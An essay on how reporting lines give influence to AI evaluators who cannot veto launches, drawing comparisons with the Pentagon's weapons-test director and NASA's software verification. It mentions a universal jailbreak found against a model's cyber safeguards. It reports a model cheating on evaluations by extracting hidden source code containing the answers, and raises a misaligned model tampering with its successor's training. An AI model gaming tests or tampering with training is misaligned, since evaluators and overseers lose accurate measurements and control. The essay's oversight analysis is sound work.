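# Reporting lines and escalation channels for AI evaluators who cannot stop a launch

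## How a reporting line gives influence to an evaluator without a veto

AI developers often let outsiders test a new system before release. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. Most are advisory, which means they report their findings and the developer decides whether to launch. An advisory evaluator's influence therefore depends on the reporting line, which is the standing route by which findings reach a named recipient, together with the rules on who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluator. Older institutions have used similar arrangements for decades. The Pentagon's test director reports on weapons without the power to cancel them, NASA has independent engineers check software that other people wrote, and listed companies pay outside auditors to examine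 their accounts.

The best-known AI evaluators include one government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which ministers launched within the British science department in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The others are private research organisations. METR publishes a graph of the length of task an AI can complete, which is the most watched measure of AI progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Apollo Research looks for signs that models scheme against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit, investigates model behaviour. All three are placing staff inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

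### A fault found before a launch

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was clearly better at hacking than the company's earlier models. Before the launch, the UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking with the model. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI reported in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that the method worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied for the test.

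OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model. OpenAI had also run separate attack campaigns with outside experts, and the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. For the institute's own jailbreak, the card lists updates but no successful retest by the institute.

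Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that such testing is of limited use if evaluators cannot verify the fix and the company has no obligation to listen. Hashim also granted that the new safeguards might hold up well. The criticism is fair, but it understates the institute's influence. The institute's finding changed the product even though the institute had no formal power over it. However, the institute could not delay the launch until it had a working copy and could run a second test.

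### Veto, sign-off, report, advice

An evaluator with a veto can stop a launch, and nobody in the organisation can overrule the decision. A required sign-off is weaker. If the evaluator refuses, the project can appeal to someone more senior, who may let it go ahead. The refusal still matters, because a named superior has to accept the risk personally. If OpenAI had needed the institute's sign-off for GPT-5.5, the launch would have had to wait after the failed retest until the institute got a working copy or someone senior chose to launch anyway.

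Where the rules require only a report, the project may launch against the evaluator's conclusion, but only after the report has reached the people entitled to it. The Pentagon's test director has roughly this kind of influence, under a statute that provides for reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By contrast, if the evaluator's role is merely advisory, the developer can ask for advice, ignore it, or launch before it arrives.

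In an early account of its approach to evaluations, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. It said that it was not responsible for release decisions and did not aim to designate any system "safe". Staff later gave a reason in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, first written in 2024. They judged the science of evaluation too new for outside tests to serve as certification.

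That is a good reason not to certify models as safe, but a weaker reason not to let evaluators block a launch. Showing that a system is safe takes a mature science, because the tester has to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while a single working jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard fails. An evaluator could consistently refuse to call any model safe and still ask for the right to hold one back until a known vulnerability is fixed.

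### The parts of a reporting line

Two evaluators with the same formal power can have very different influence, depending on details of the reporting line such as who appoints them and who can remove them. For an outside organisation, removal usually means that the developer doesn't offer access to its next model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, listed barriers that auditors face at a 2024 workshop, including a lack of protection against retaliation and weak accountability for the companies they audit. Paying an evaluator gives the developer similar leverage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, presumably for this reason, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

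Reporting lines also differ in whether a report reaches its recipient unfiltered, meaning without approval or editing by the people whose work it judges. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published assessment of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that they were checking for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though it apparently did not use that right. METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Had METR not disclosed this arrangement, readers of the approved text could not have known whether OpenAI had blocked any conclusions.

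The recipient of a complete report can also ignore it. A duty to respond requires the recipient to answer a finding, in writing or by action, within a set time. The recipient can answer "we disagree", but anyone who investigates a later failure can then find out who disagreed and when. Publication gives people outside the organisation a similar record. Hashim could criticise the GPT-5.5 launch only because the jailbreak and the missing retest were on the public record.

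An evaluator's influence probably depends most on who receives the report, and four audiences recur across the institutions compared here. Technical authorities are senior engineers or safety officials outside the project's management. They can follow the evidence and may be able to withhold agreement, but they usually work for the same organisation as the project. A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, but few directors could check a jailbreak themselves. Legislatures and regulators control budgets and law but tend to move slowly. The public cannot give orders, but it can act through customers, courts, journalists and votes.

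### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why a second audience can matter to a decision-maker who already knows about the fault. In the example, an evaluator reports a fault, and everyone agrees that it gives the launch a 0.1 probability of serious failure. The decision-maker would lose 30 units from a failure, in money, reputation or career, and 5 from delaying long enough to remove the fault. The expected loss from launching is 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is less than 5, so a rational decision-maker who has understood the report launches.

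Now suppose that a second audience, such as a board committee, also has the report and would impose a further loss of 40 on a decision-maker who ignored the warning and then suffered the failure. The expected loss from launching rises to 0.1 × (30 + 40) = 7, so the decision-maker now does better to delay. This is true even though the evidence is the same and the evaluator still cannot stop the launch.

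The decision-maker does better to delay when p × (C + S) is greater than D, where p is the probability of failure, C is the decision-maker's own cost if the launch fails, S is the penalty the second audience would add, and D is the cost of delay. With no second audience, the evaluator has to persuade the decision-maker that the risk exceeds 5/30, or about 17%. With the penalty of 40, the threshold falls to 5/70, or about 7%. Advice alone is therefore enough when the evaluator can persuade the decision-maker that the risk is above 17%. The second audience changes the decision when the risk is between 7% and 17%, where launching would otherwise be a reasonable gamble for the decision-maker but possibly a bad one for everyone else.

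The penalty can also be too large. If it were 400 instead of 40, the decision-maker would delay the launch over any risk above about 1.2%. Whether that is wise depends on how much a failure would harm outsiders.

All this assumes that the second audience gets the warning. Suppose the finding has to go through three layers of management, and each passes it on intact with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%, even though each layer is fairly reliable. If the second audience punishes only when it received the warning, the expected penalty falls to about 51% of what it would be if the warning always arrived.

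| Route to the second audience | Chance the warning arrives intact | Expected cost of launching | Cost of delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second audience | – | 3.0 | 5 | Launch |
| Direct | 100% | 7.0 | 5 | Delay |
| Through three layers | 51% | 5.05 | 5 | Delay, barely |
| Through four layers | 41% | 4.6 | 5 | Launch |

Adding one more layer of management cancels the whole effect. The calculation treats the layers as independent, which is doubtful because a company probably has either several managers who soften bad news or none. An investigation after a failure may also uncover the original report, and a decision-maker who expects that will act as if the reporting line were more direct than it is.

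### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example takes the evaluator's report as given, but evaluators edit their own reports before any manager sees them. An evaluator that needs access to a company's future models has a reason to soften its criticism of the current ones. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR said it omitted these claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it stood by its conclusions. That explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't easily distinguish sound editorial judgment from softening to keep access, and an unfiltered line to a board doesn't help them do so.

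A reporting line also affects how project managers behave. The penalty in the example applies when managers ignore a warning, so they have a motive to prevent one. Suppose they privately know the risk is 0.1. With a warning on file, their best choice is to delay, which gives them a loss of 5. With no warning, they launch and their expected loss is 3, so withholding evidence from the evaluator leaves them 2 units better off. This is a concern for AI testing because much of the useful evidence is inside the company. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR drew on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share, and it counted the sharing as a reassuring sign. It also saw merit in trying out assessments without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. An evaluator that reports to a regulator might have more influence over how its findings are handled, but find less.

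Some recipients cannot judge an evaluator's findings. METR's standard measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A specialist can follow that reasoning, but a director or legislator could use the same results to defend almost any decision. A powerful audience may therefore need its own technical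 staff before it can help the evaluator much.

Timing also affects whether the decision-maker fixes a fault. A fault that costs 5 to fix on the eve of a launch might cost 2 a few months earlier, and the decision-maker in the example would then fix it even if nobody else were watching. Outside testers have tended to arrive late. The AI Security Institute described a tiered system in which a worrying result from quick automated tests triggers slower ones, the deepest of which can take several weeks. If testing starts shortly before release, the most serious findings are likely to arrive last, when delay is most expensive.

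Apollo Research doubts that the launch is the right decision to attach an evaluator to. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The company argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. For such risks, the evaluator needs to report to someone with authority over how the company trains and uses its models in-house, well before anyone sets a launch date.

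## The Pentagon's weapons tester and its reports to Congress, 1983–2024

Before 1983, each US military service ran the final tests on the weapons it wanted to buy, and the Defense Department reported the results to Congress. The services had test agencies separate from the offices developing the weapons, and these agencies often found serious faults. But the services could overrule their own testers, and Congress might never learn of it.

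Frank Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave the Senate examples of both problems. Conahan was a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In 1982 the Navy's test force recommended against approving the F/A-18 jet as an attack aircraft, partly because of its short range. The Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had fixed the problems or would fix them. The Defense Department left the range problem out of the summary it sent to Congress. It also left out weaknesses that the Army's evaluators had found in the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and it overstated the accuracy of the conventionally armed Tomahawk missile.

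Senator William Roth, whose opening statement at the same hearing appears in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), blamed pressure to reach production as fast as possible. The pressure came from the contractor and from Pentagon officers and civilians whose reputations depended on the weapon. Roth didn't think this hurry was all bad, provided that somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

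Conahan supported the bill to create a new test director but also mentioned a smaller remedy, which was to have the services' existing testers report directly to the Secretary of Defense and perhaps to congressional committees. This would have improved how findings were reported but left the services in charge of the testers' careers. Congress chose the new office, despite what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leadership. The law took effect in November 1983.

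### The director's position

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code creates the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and section 4171 (numbered 2399 until 2022) governs the operational tests of each major weapon. In these tests, ordinary troops use the equipment in the field under realistic combat conditions. They come after most developmental tests, which check whether a design meets its technical specifications.

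The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must choose based on fitness for the job, without regard to party. The President can remove the director for any reason, including an unwelcome report, but must give the reasons to both Houses of Congress, which also receive the director's reports.

The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The services must promptly hand over their operational test results, and the director can send observers to any operational test and see any departmental record the director considers necessary. By contrast, when METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share.

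Other provisions protect the office's resources and its access to Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President's budget must show the office's funding separately, the office must have "sufficient" staff, and the director must comply with any congressional committee's request for test information. Congress did not specify how many staff would be sufficient. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) records that the office's authorised staff fell from 48 to 41 between 1990 and 1997, while the number of programmes it oversaw rose from 186 to 219.

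Each year the director also sends a report on all this testing to the Secretary, other senior officials and Congress at the same time, so the Secretary does not see it first. Since 1994, if the report is classified, the director has also had to produce an unclassified version. In 2022, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress required that version to be free of the distribution controls that officials can place on unclassified documents. None of these provisions prevented the staff cuts and withdrawn public reports of 2025–2026.

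The services gained a formal way to disagree with the annual report. In 2016 Congress allowed the service secretaries to comment on it, as the Secretary of Defense already could. A 2017 law gave each service secretary 45 days to send Congress a separate report with any concerns or updated information, and Congress rewrote the 2016 clause in 2019. The 2017 law did not require a service to respond, but a service that did had to put its objections in writing, where congressional staff could compare them with the director's evidence.

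### A gate that opens when the report arrives

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code gives the director more influence by tying the director's work to the decision to move a new weapon beyond low-rate initial production. A weapon normally starts with this small run, which supplies units for testing. Moving beyond it, usually to full-rate production, is a larger commitment.

The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before operational tests of a major weapon can begin, and decides how many units the programme must provide. The programme pays for the tests from its own budget, but its contractor's employees cannot help run them, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

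After the tests, the director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if typical troops can carry out their mission with it, and suitable if it is also reliable, safe and maintainable enough to use in the field. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries, and the armed services and appropriations committees in Congress. The committees must receive it in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary did. The Secretary can attach comments but can't edit the text.

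The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have received the report. Even a report that condemns the weapon meets this requirement, and there is no waiting period, so the department could approve production the next day. However, Congress would know the director's findings and could respond by changing the weapon's funding.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to wait for the UK institute's report before launching GPT-5.5, but it could then have launched even if the institute had broken the safeguards a second time.

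The director can sometimes use the report as leverage. In 2013 the Navy wanted to start full-rate production of the P-8A, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, but had postponed tests of its ability to search wide areas. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the director told the Navy it would not get the pre-production report until they agreed on a test plan for the next version, which would include that ability. The Navy agreed to a more rigorous plan and entered full-rate production on schedule. The director could not reject the aircraft, but the Navy had a reason to settle because it needed the report by a certain date.

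The military can start using a weapon before the final production decision, and GAO pointed out in 1997 that the director did not have to report before the services fielded a new system. In 2006, Congress required the director to report to the Secretary and the committees "as soon as practicable" after any early decision to send a weapon into operational use or release procurement money for it. The Secretary can therefore still go ahead before Congress gets the report. A report tied to the launch of an AI model would likewise come too late for the internal use that worries Apollo Research.

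### The sentence that Congress deleted

Until 1993, section 139 required the director to report to the Secretary of Defense personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress removed that requirement, and in 1994 it added a provision, still in force, that lets the director communicate views directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without the approval or agreement of any other official in the department.

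The new sentence is somewhat weaker because it guarantees only that the director can speak to the Secretary, whereas the old one had the director report to the Secretary. A Secretary could apparently put another official in charge of the office's daily business, as long as that official was not responsible for acquisition, but the director could still bypass that official and speak to the Secretary directly.

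Even before the 1994 sentence was added, the director still had the most important protection. The pre-production report had to reach Congress unaltered, and the department could not make its final decision without it. An official who softened the director's message to the Secretary would have had to explain why Congress had a harsher version.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace ageing helicopters, and the full-rate production decision was due in December 2000, according to the DoD Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000).

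An Osprey crashed in April 2000. One possible cause was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends too fast into its own disturbed air and loses lift. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) shows that the programme had planned to test the aircraft's handling, including in vortex ring state, under 103 flight conditions. The programme reduced the number to 49 to save money and time, and its pilots flew only 33.

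On November 17, 2000, the test director, Philip Coyle, reported that the Osprey was effective, with large improvements in range, speed and payload, but not suitable, because it was unreliable and needed too much maintenance. He also wanted more testing of vortex ring state and raised concerns about the powerful downward wind from the rotors.

The Navy's test force had used the same data and found the aircraft suitable. Brigadier General James Amos of the Marine Corps defended that view at a press conference, recorded in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). He argued that during the tests mechanics had been new to the aircraft and spare parts had been short. The share of aircraft fit for missions rose from 57% in the tests to 73% in early November. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers, but Coyle was judging the aircraft as tested, while the Marines were judging what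 they expected it to become.

The Marines could have been right about the trend, but their recent figures were weaker evidence than the tests. The figures covered 13 days and nine aircraft, all from the training squadron at New River in North Carolina. In January 2001 the commander of the V-22 squadron there admitted falsifying maintenance records, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing. His admission illustrates why a buyer might want an independent test, though it does not prove that the November figures were false.

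The report was already public when the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said at the press conference that he did not believe anyone had briefed the Secretary, William Cohen, on it. This was 13 days after the date on the report. Coyle had not briefed Cohen, but the head of the Marine Corps had kept him "fully informed" about the aircraft. One journalist at the press conference had read the two-inch-thick report several times. Bacon maintained that Coyle considered the aircraft ready for production, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *MV-22 ready for Full-Rate Production* (2000) announced the same conclusion, citing 118 improvements.

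A second Osprey crashed in December. The two accidents killed 23 marines, according to a later U.S. Senate hearing. Cohen postponed the production decision and appointed an outside panel to review the programme. The panel's chairman, General John Dailey (2001), told Congress that Cohen had acted because of the accidents and "other testing issues". GAO had also warned the department and, in the summary of *Defense Acquisitions*, attributed the postponement to its own findings.

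The second crash was probably the decisive cause of the delay, since the department had been defending the aircraft two weeks earlier. Coyle's report had more influence on what happened during the delay. Engineers completely redesigned the area around the engines and made the aircraft more reliable, according to the director's office, usually abbreviated DOT&E (DOT&E, 2003). The services planned a second round of operational tests to address most of the issues Coyle had raised (DOT&E, 2004). In September 2005, a later director found the aircraft effective and suitable, and the department approved full-rate production (DOT&E, *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*, 2005). Without the crash, the Marines might have started full-rate production almost five years earlier and made some of these repairs on aircraft already in service.

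### Adverse reports that did not stop production

The director's report on Joint STARS, an Air Force plane that tracks vehicles on the ground by radar, had much less effect. The plane met only 18 of 71 performance criteria in its tests, and the other 53 needed more testing. The director judged it unsuitable as tested, while the Air Force called it suitable with deficiencies. When hills blocked the radar, the Air Force wrote that there was nothing significant to report, and the director objected that the crew could not see anything.

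The department approved full-rate production anyway. In response to the report, it ordered more tests, but it did not require the director to approve the plan for them, which left the Air Force largely in control. The Air Force sent the director its test plans without allowing enough time for a review, and did not expect to need approval. A senior Air Force test official argued that the director had no oversight role at this stage.

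The M1A2 tank also entered full-rate production against the director's advice, but with a better outcome. During tests in 1993, its turret moved without a command, its machine gun fired by accident and its hot surfaces burned people. The Army claimed that further operational tests were unnecessary. The director obtained a letter from the Secretary of Defense requiring them, and the letter accompanied the report to Congress. When the problems returned in 1995, the Army suspended the tests and changed the design again. It resumed testing in July 1996, and the safety faults did not recur.

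Both reports were adverse, but neither stopped production. The main difference was that the department's orders for the tank required a further test of specific faults and gave the director oversight of it, while its orders for the plane left the director's role unclear. In 1997, GAO recommended that the director approve follow-on tests whenever the department went ahead with an unproven weapon, and report the results to Congress. The department agreed only in part, because it thought the annual report was usually enough.

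Sometimes another organisation acts on a finding after the buyer has accepted the risk. The director insisted on a large parachute drop from C-17 transport planes before full-rate production, although the Air Force wanted to wait. The test confirmed that turbulence behind planes in close formation could make parachutes partly collapse. The department still approved production, but the Army, whose soldiers would be jumping, had not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation by the time of GAO's review.

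### Does independent testing cost too much?

Programme managers have long complained that the director demands unnecessary tests, which add cost and delay. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office was impeding reforms meant to make weapons buying quicker and cheaper. The next year the department proposed cutting the office's authority, but Congress did not adopt the proposals. In 1995 a House committee recommended repealing section 139. David Pryor, one of the senators behind the original law, warned in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995) that repeal would mean "students grading their own exams" again. The Senate had already opposed repeal unanimously, and the section remained law.

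Part of the dispute is about what a test is for. POGO's *Independent weapons testing comes under fire again*, from a watchdog group that supports the office, attributes the complaints to an industry campaign to limit tests to what the contract requires. Programme managers have a reasonable point that it seems unfair to fail a weapon for something nobody asked the contractor to build, but a weapon can meet its contract and still not do what its users need. In 2011 the director warned that the Army's new Paladin howitzer would not protect its crew from the threats it was likely to meet. The Army responded by changing the requirement so that the howitzer would travel only on cleared routes. The director cited recent combat experience to show that this was unrealistic, and the under secretary in charge of acquisition ordered the Army to develop an armour kit. The first five kits were expected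 to cost $1.6 million, and testing them did not significantly change the programme's test costs or timetable.

GAO's 2015 review gives the best available figures on how often the military services and the director have significant disputes over testing. The director oversaw 454 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO asked the services which of these had involved such disputes, and they named 42, or about 9%. Since the services were the ones complaining, they had little reason to leave cases out. Over the same period the director approved 620 test plans of various kinds and rejected 14, or about 2%, including one rejected because the programme had sent in the wrong version.

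GAO then studied ten of the most serious disputes. It found that the director had valid concerns in all ten, and that most ended, or were likely to end, in the director's favour at limited cost. Three were expensive or disruptive enough to need a decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. According to the director's staff, these were the only three disputes among the 454 programmes to reach either official.

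| Programme | What the director wanted | Estimated cost or delay | Status in June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | An unmanned ship for missile tests too dangerous for a crew | $320–470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million | Unresolved |
| F-35 fighter | Better facilities for testing against current electronic threats | About $491 million, from outside the F-35 budget | Secretary approved the money in 2012 |
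| Gerald R. Ford aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion test before the ship's first deployment | One to six months' delay | Unresolved |

The escalation channel worked well in the F-35 dispute. The programme's managers accepted that the aircraft needed testing against current threats but did not want to pay for new test ranges. The Secretary's office commissioned a separate study, which confirmed the director's concerns, and the Secretary then found the money elsewhere. The ranges would also serve other weapons, so charging their whole cost to one programme would have given its managers a good reason to resist a worthwhile test.

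These figures contradict the claim that the director routinely causes large overruns, but they are less informative about small delays. A low rejection rate could mean that the director is easy to satisfy, or that programmes spend months revising their plans before submitting them. Service officials complained to GAO about slow approvals. In 2011 the director's office estimated, based on 78 programmes, that operational testing added about 1% to the total cost of acquiring a weapon. The estimate is useful, but it comes from the office under criticism. GAO is not entirely neutral either, since it had supported stronger independent testing before the office existed.

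The individual cases also support both sides. Marine Corps officials reported about a year's delay and $2 million in extra costs during operational tests of a new combat helmet, and partly blamed the director's test standards. But the helmet had failed one test because a manufacturing change had weakened it. In an earlier case, the director required soldiers to carry Javelin anti-tank missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave their launch tubes because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. A cheaper test without the carrying would probably have missed the fault.

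The cost of fixing a problem depends largely on when the director raises it. In 2013 the director warned that the Air Force's reliability requirement for a new long-range radar, an average of 720 hours between critical failures, was unrealistic. The Air Force had not yet asked companies for development bids. It reduced the figure to 495 hours after a short delay, and programme officials reported no extra cost. Most operational testing, however, happens late in a programme, when little development money is left and the factory may already be producing units that need repair.

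But getting involved earlier can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. In 1995 the Secretary of Defense ordered wider use of joint working teams, in which the director's staff worked with programme managers to try to settle disagreements early. One staff member told GAO they had been the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people. The department's inspector general recommended that the director take part without a vote, so that the office would not share responsibility for decisions it might later have to criticise.

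## NASA's independent software verification: placement and funding since 1986

The engineers who independently check NASA's spacecraft software call their work independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that the finished system does what its users need, though in practice engineers treat the two as one job. Like the Pentagon's test director, NASA's verifiers can report a fault but cannot stop a launch. Since 1986, people have argued mainly about who should pay for the verifiers' work and who should decide what they examine.

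### From Challenger to Fairmont

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Software did not cause the accident, but the presidential commission that investigated it found wider weaknesses in NASA's safety work. According to a summary by the National Academies, these included safety staff who were too close to the organisations they had to check, and information that did not reach the right managers.

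The commission also wanted an outside audit by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering. The Council's panel reported in January 1988 that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's primary flight software, also carried out the supposedly independent check of it. According to the Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), the panel wanted organisations outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed the vehicle to be responsible for this check. A House committee made a similar demand in March. In May NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics, a company outside the software development teams, to provide independent verification and validation (IV&V).

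NASA had followed only half of the panel's advice. Intermetrics was a separate company, but the Shuttle programme controlled its budget and soon planned to stop paying for IV&V. The General Accounting Office (1991) found that the programme had implemented only 6 of the 219 recommendations from this work. The programme had decided that 133 were invalid or needed no software change, had put off 29 minor ones, and had not yet decided on the other 51. Programme officials concluded that IV&V added little and that its $4 million a year would do more good elsewhere.

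Catching one fatal error matters more than catching a hundred untidy documents, so six out of 219 is less damning than it looks. When the National Research Council reviewed the contract in 1992, it counted 37 error reports that the verifiers had written or prompted. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, and the developers' own checks had missed several of these. One could have shut down all the main engines.

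IV&V was also cheap. By 1992 it cost $3.2 million a year, compared with well over $100 million for all the flight software and about $2 billion for a replacement Shuttle. Counting the loss of the vehicle alone, IV&V would have paid for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by only 0.16 percentage points, or 1 in 625. The Council thought nobody could measure software risk accurately, so this calculation can't prove that IV&V was worth the money.

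The Council advised NASA to keep IV&V. In its final report the next year, it repeated the 1988 advice to move IV&V outside the Shuttle programme. IV&V outlasted the Shuttle. According to a NASA history (2014), the agency completed more than 22 years of Shuttle IV&V in 2012.

Congress chose where NASA's verifiers would work. In October 1991 it ordered NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility, which was completed in Fairmont in May 1994. The space station began using the new programme that year, two years after the General Accounting Office's *Space Station* (1992) criticised the lack of IV&V for the station's critical flight software.

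The Fairmont programme began under NASA's headquarters safety office. In 1996 NASA assigned it to Ames Research Center in California, with a focus on research. NASA moved it to Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland in 2000. The NASA IV&V Facility said in an annual report that Goddard was a better fit because it developed hardware and software for missions.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defined them as follows:

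- **Technical independence** means that the verifiers had no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where practical.
- **Managerial independence** means that the verifiers belong to an organisation outside the developer and the programme. They decide what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue.
- **Financial independence** means that somebody outside the developer and the programme controls the verifiers' budget, so that managers cannot divert the money or use it to apply pressure.

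Technical independence was not enough for TDRS-K, a NASA communications satellite. In 2009 NASA identified the satellite's software as a candidate for IV&V but had no money to examine it. The project arranged extra checks by people outside the development team, but managed and paid for those checks itself. After launch, the software let noise from a gyro, a sensor that helps track which way a spacecraft is facing, interfere with the satellite's progress to its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send a correction.

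The NASA Office of Inspector General's 2014 audit, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, describes the case and acknowledges that IV&V might not have caught the fault. But the verifiers had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function, and they could have examined the software that controlled the gyro.

Managerial independence can also mean little in practice. In the early 1990s the safety office at Johnson Space Center, which ran the Shuttle programme, reported to the centre's director and not to the programme. But some of its money for IV&V-related work came from the programme, and it lacked the staff, expertise and tools to replace Intermetrics. The office proposed to take over part of the work by checking that developers had followed their procedures, without evaluating the software itself.

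Secure funding would not help much either if the verifiers depended on the developer's tools. If they ran every test on the developer's simulator, and the simulator contained the same wrong assumption as the flight software, the software would pass.

The Council described four common arrangements, which combine these kinds of independence differently.

| Arrangement | Who checks the software | Who directs and funds the checking | Independence |
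|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate company or team | Part of the customer's organisation outside the project | All three kinds |
| Modified | A separate company | The organisation managing the development | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | The developer's own staff | A different manager at the same company | Some technical and managerial |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff | The developers' own management | None, except the verifiers' integrity |

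Intermetrics worked under the modified arrangement. "Embedded" means something different in AI, where OpenAI's embedded evaluators belong to outside organisations and so are more independent than the embedded verifiers in the table.

### How a manager can narrow the search

The Shuttle's software stored some numbers in double precision and others in single precision, which keeps fewer digits but uses less memory. Mixing the two can cause errors. After one such error, the programme's software control board asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for other places where the software did this. Intermetrics searched under its separate systems-engineering role, which the programme also funded. The company built a tool that found more than 3,400 cases in the primary software, but it lacked the time and money to search the backup software too.

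The programme then had to work out which cases were dangerous. To save money, it investigated only safety-critical functions in detail. This excluded the Lambert routine, which calculated the engine firings needed to meet another spacecraft. In May 1992, a mismatch in precision stopped the routine from finding a solution while the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a satellite in need of repair. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before it worked around the problem by sending a suitable value from the ground.

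The National Research Council thought that Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had continued its analysis, though nobody can be sure. Because the programme limited the analysis, it had no finding about the Lambert routine to reject and did not have to explain to headquarters why the routine was safe.

A project manager who pays for verification can avoid bad news more easily by paying for fewer checks than by disputing the findings. Rejecting a finding leaves a record of the disagreement, but cutting the checks may leave only a record of a smaller contract. The Shuttle programme's independent verification and validation (IV&V) contract originally supported 40 people, and 24 by 1992.

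A manager who has to save money will naturally cut checks on the parts that seem safest, even when acting in good faith. This removes outside scrutiny where the manager is most confident, even if that confidence is mistaken.

An AI developer that pays an evaluator's computing costs, as OpenAI does for Transluce, could similarly narrow the evaluator's work by funding fewer tests, even if it accepted every result.

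### What happened to a finding

Intermetrics and its subcontractor, which verified Shuttle software, reported three errors that could destroy the vehicle if it switched to the backup software during an emergency soon after launch. A verifier who found such an error would write a discrepancy report, the programme's formal record of a software error. The programme rated errors by their possible consequences, however unlikely, so an error like this would be Severity 1.

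The project might reply that crew procedures already ruled out the situation. If it was right, the error would be rated Severity 1N, the category for potentially fatal errors that procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits should prevent. The two sides could agree about the code and still disagree about the rating, because it would depend on how far they trusted astronauts to follow the procedure in an emergency.

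The software control board then made the final decision on software changes, though the verifiers took part in its meetings. The board could order a correction, defer it to a later update, or accept the risk through a waiver. The verifiers found seven Severity 1 errors in emergency scenarios, and the programme granted waivers for six of them. On one flight in 1992, the primary software had 50 waivers, three of them for Severity 1N errors.

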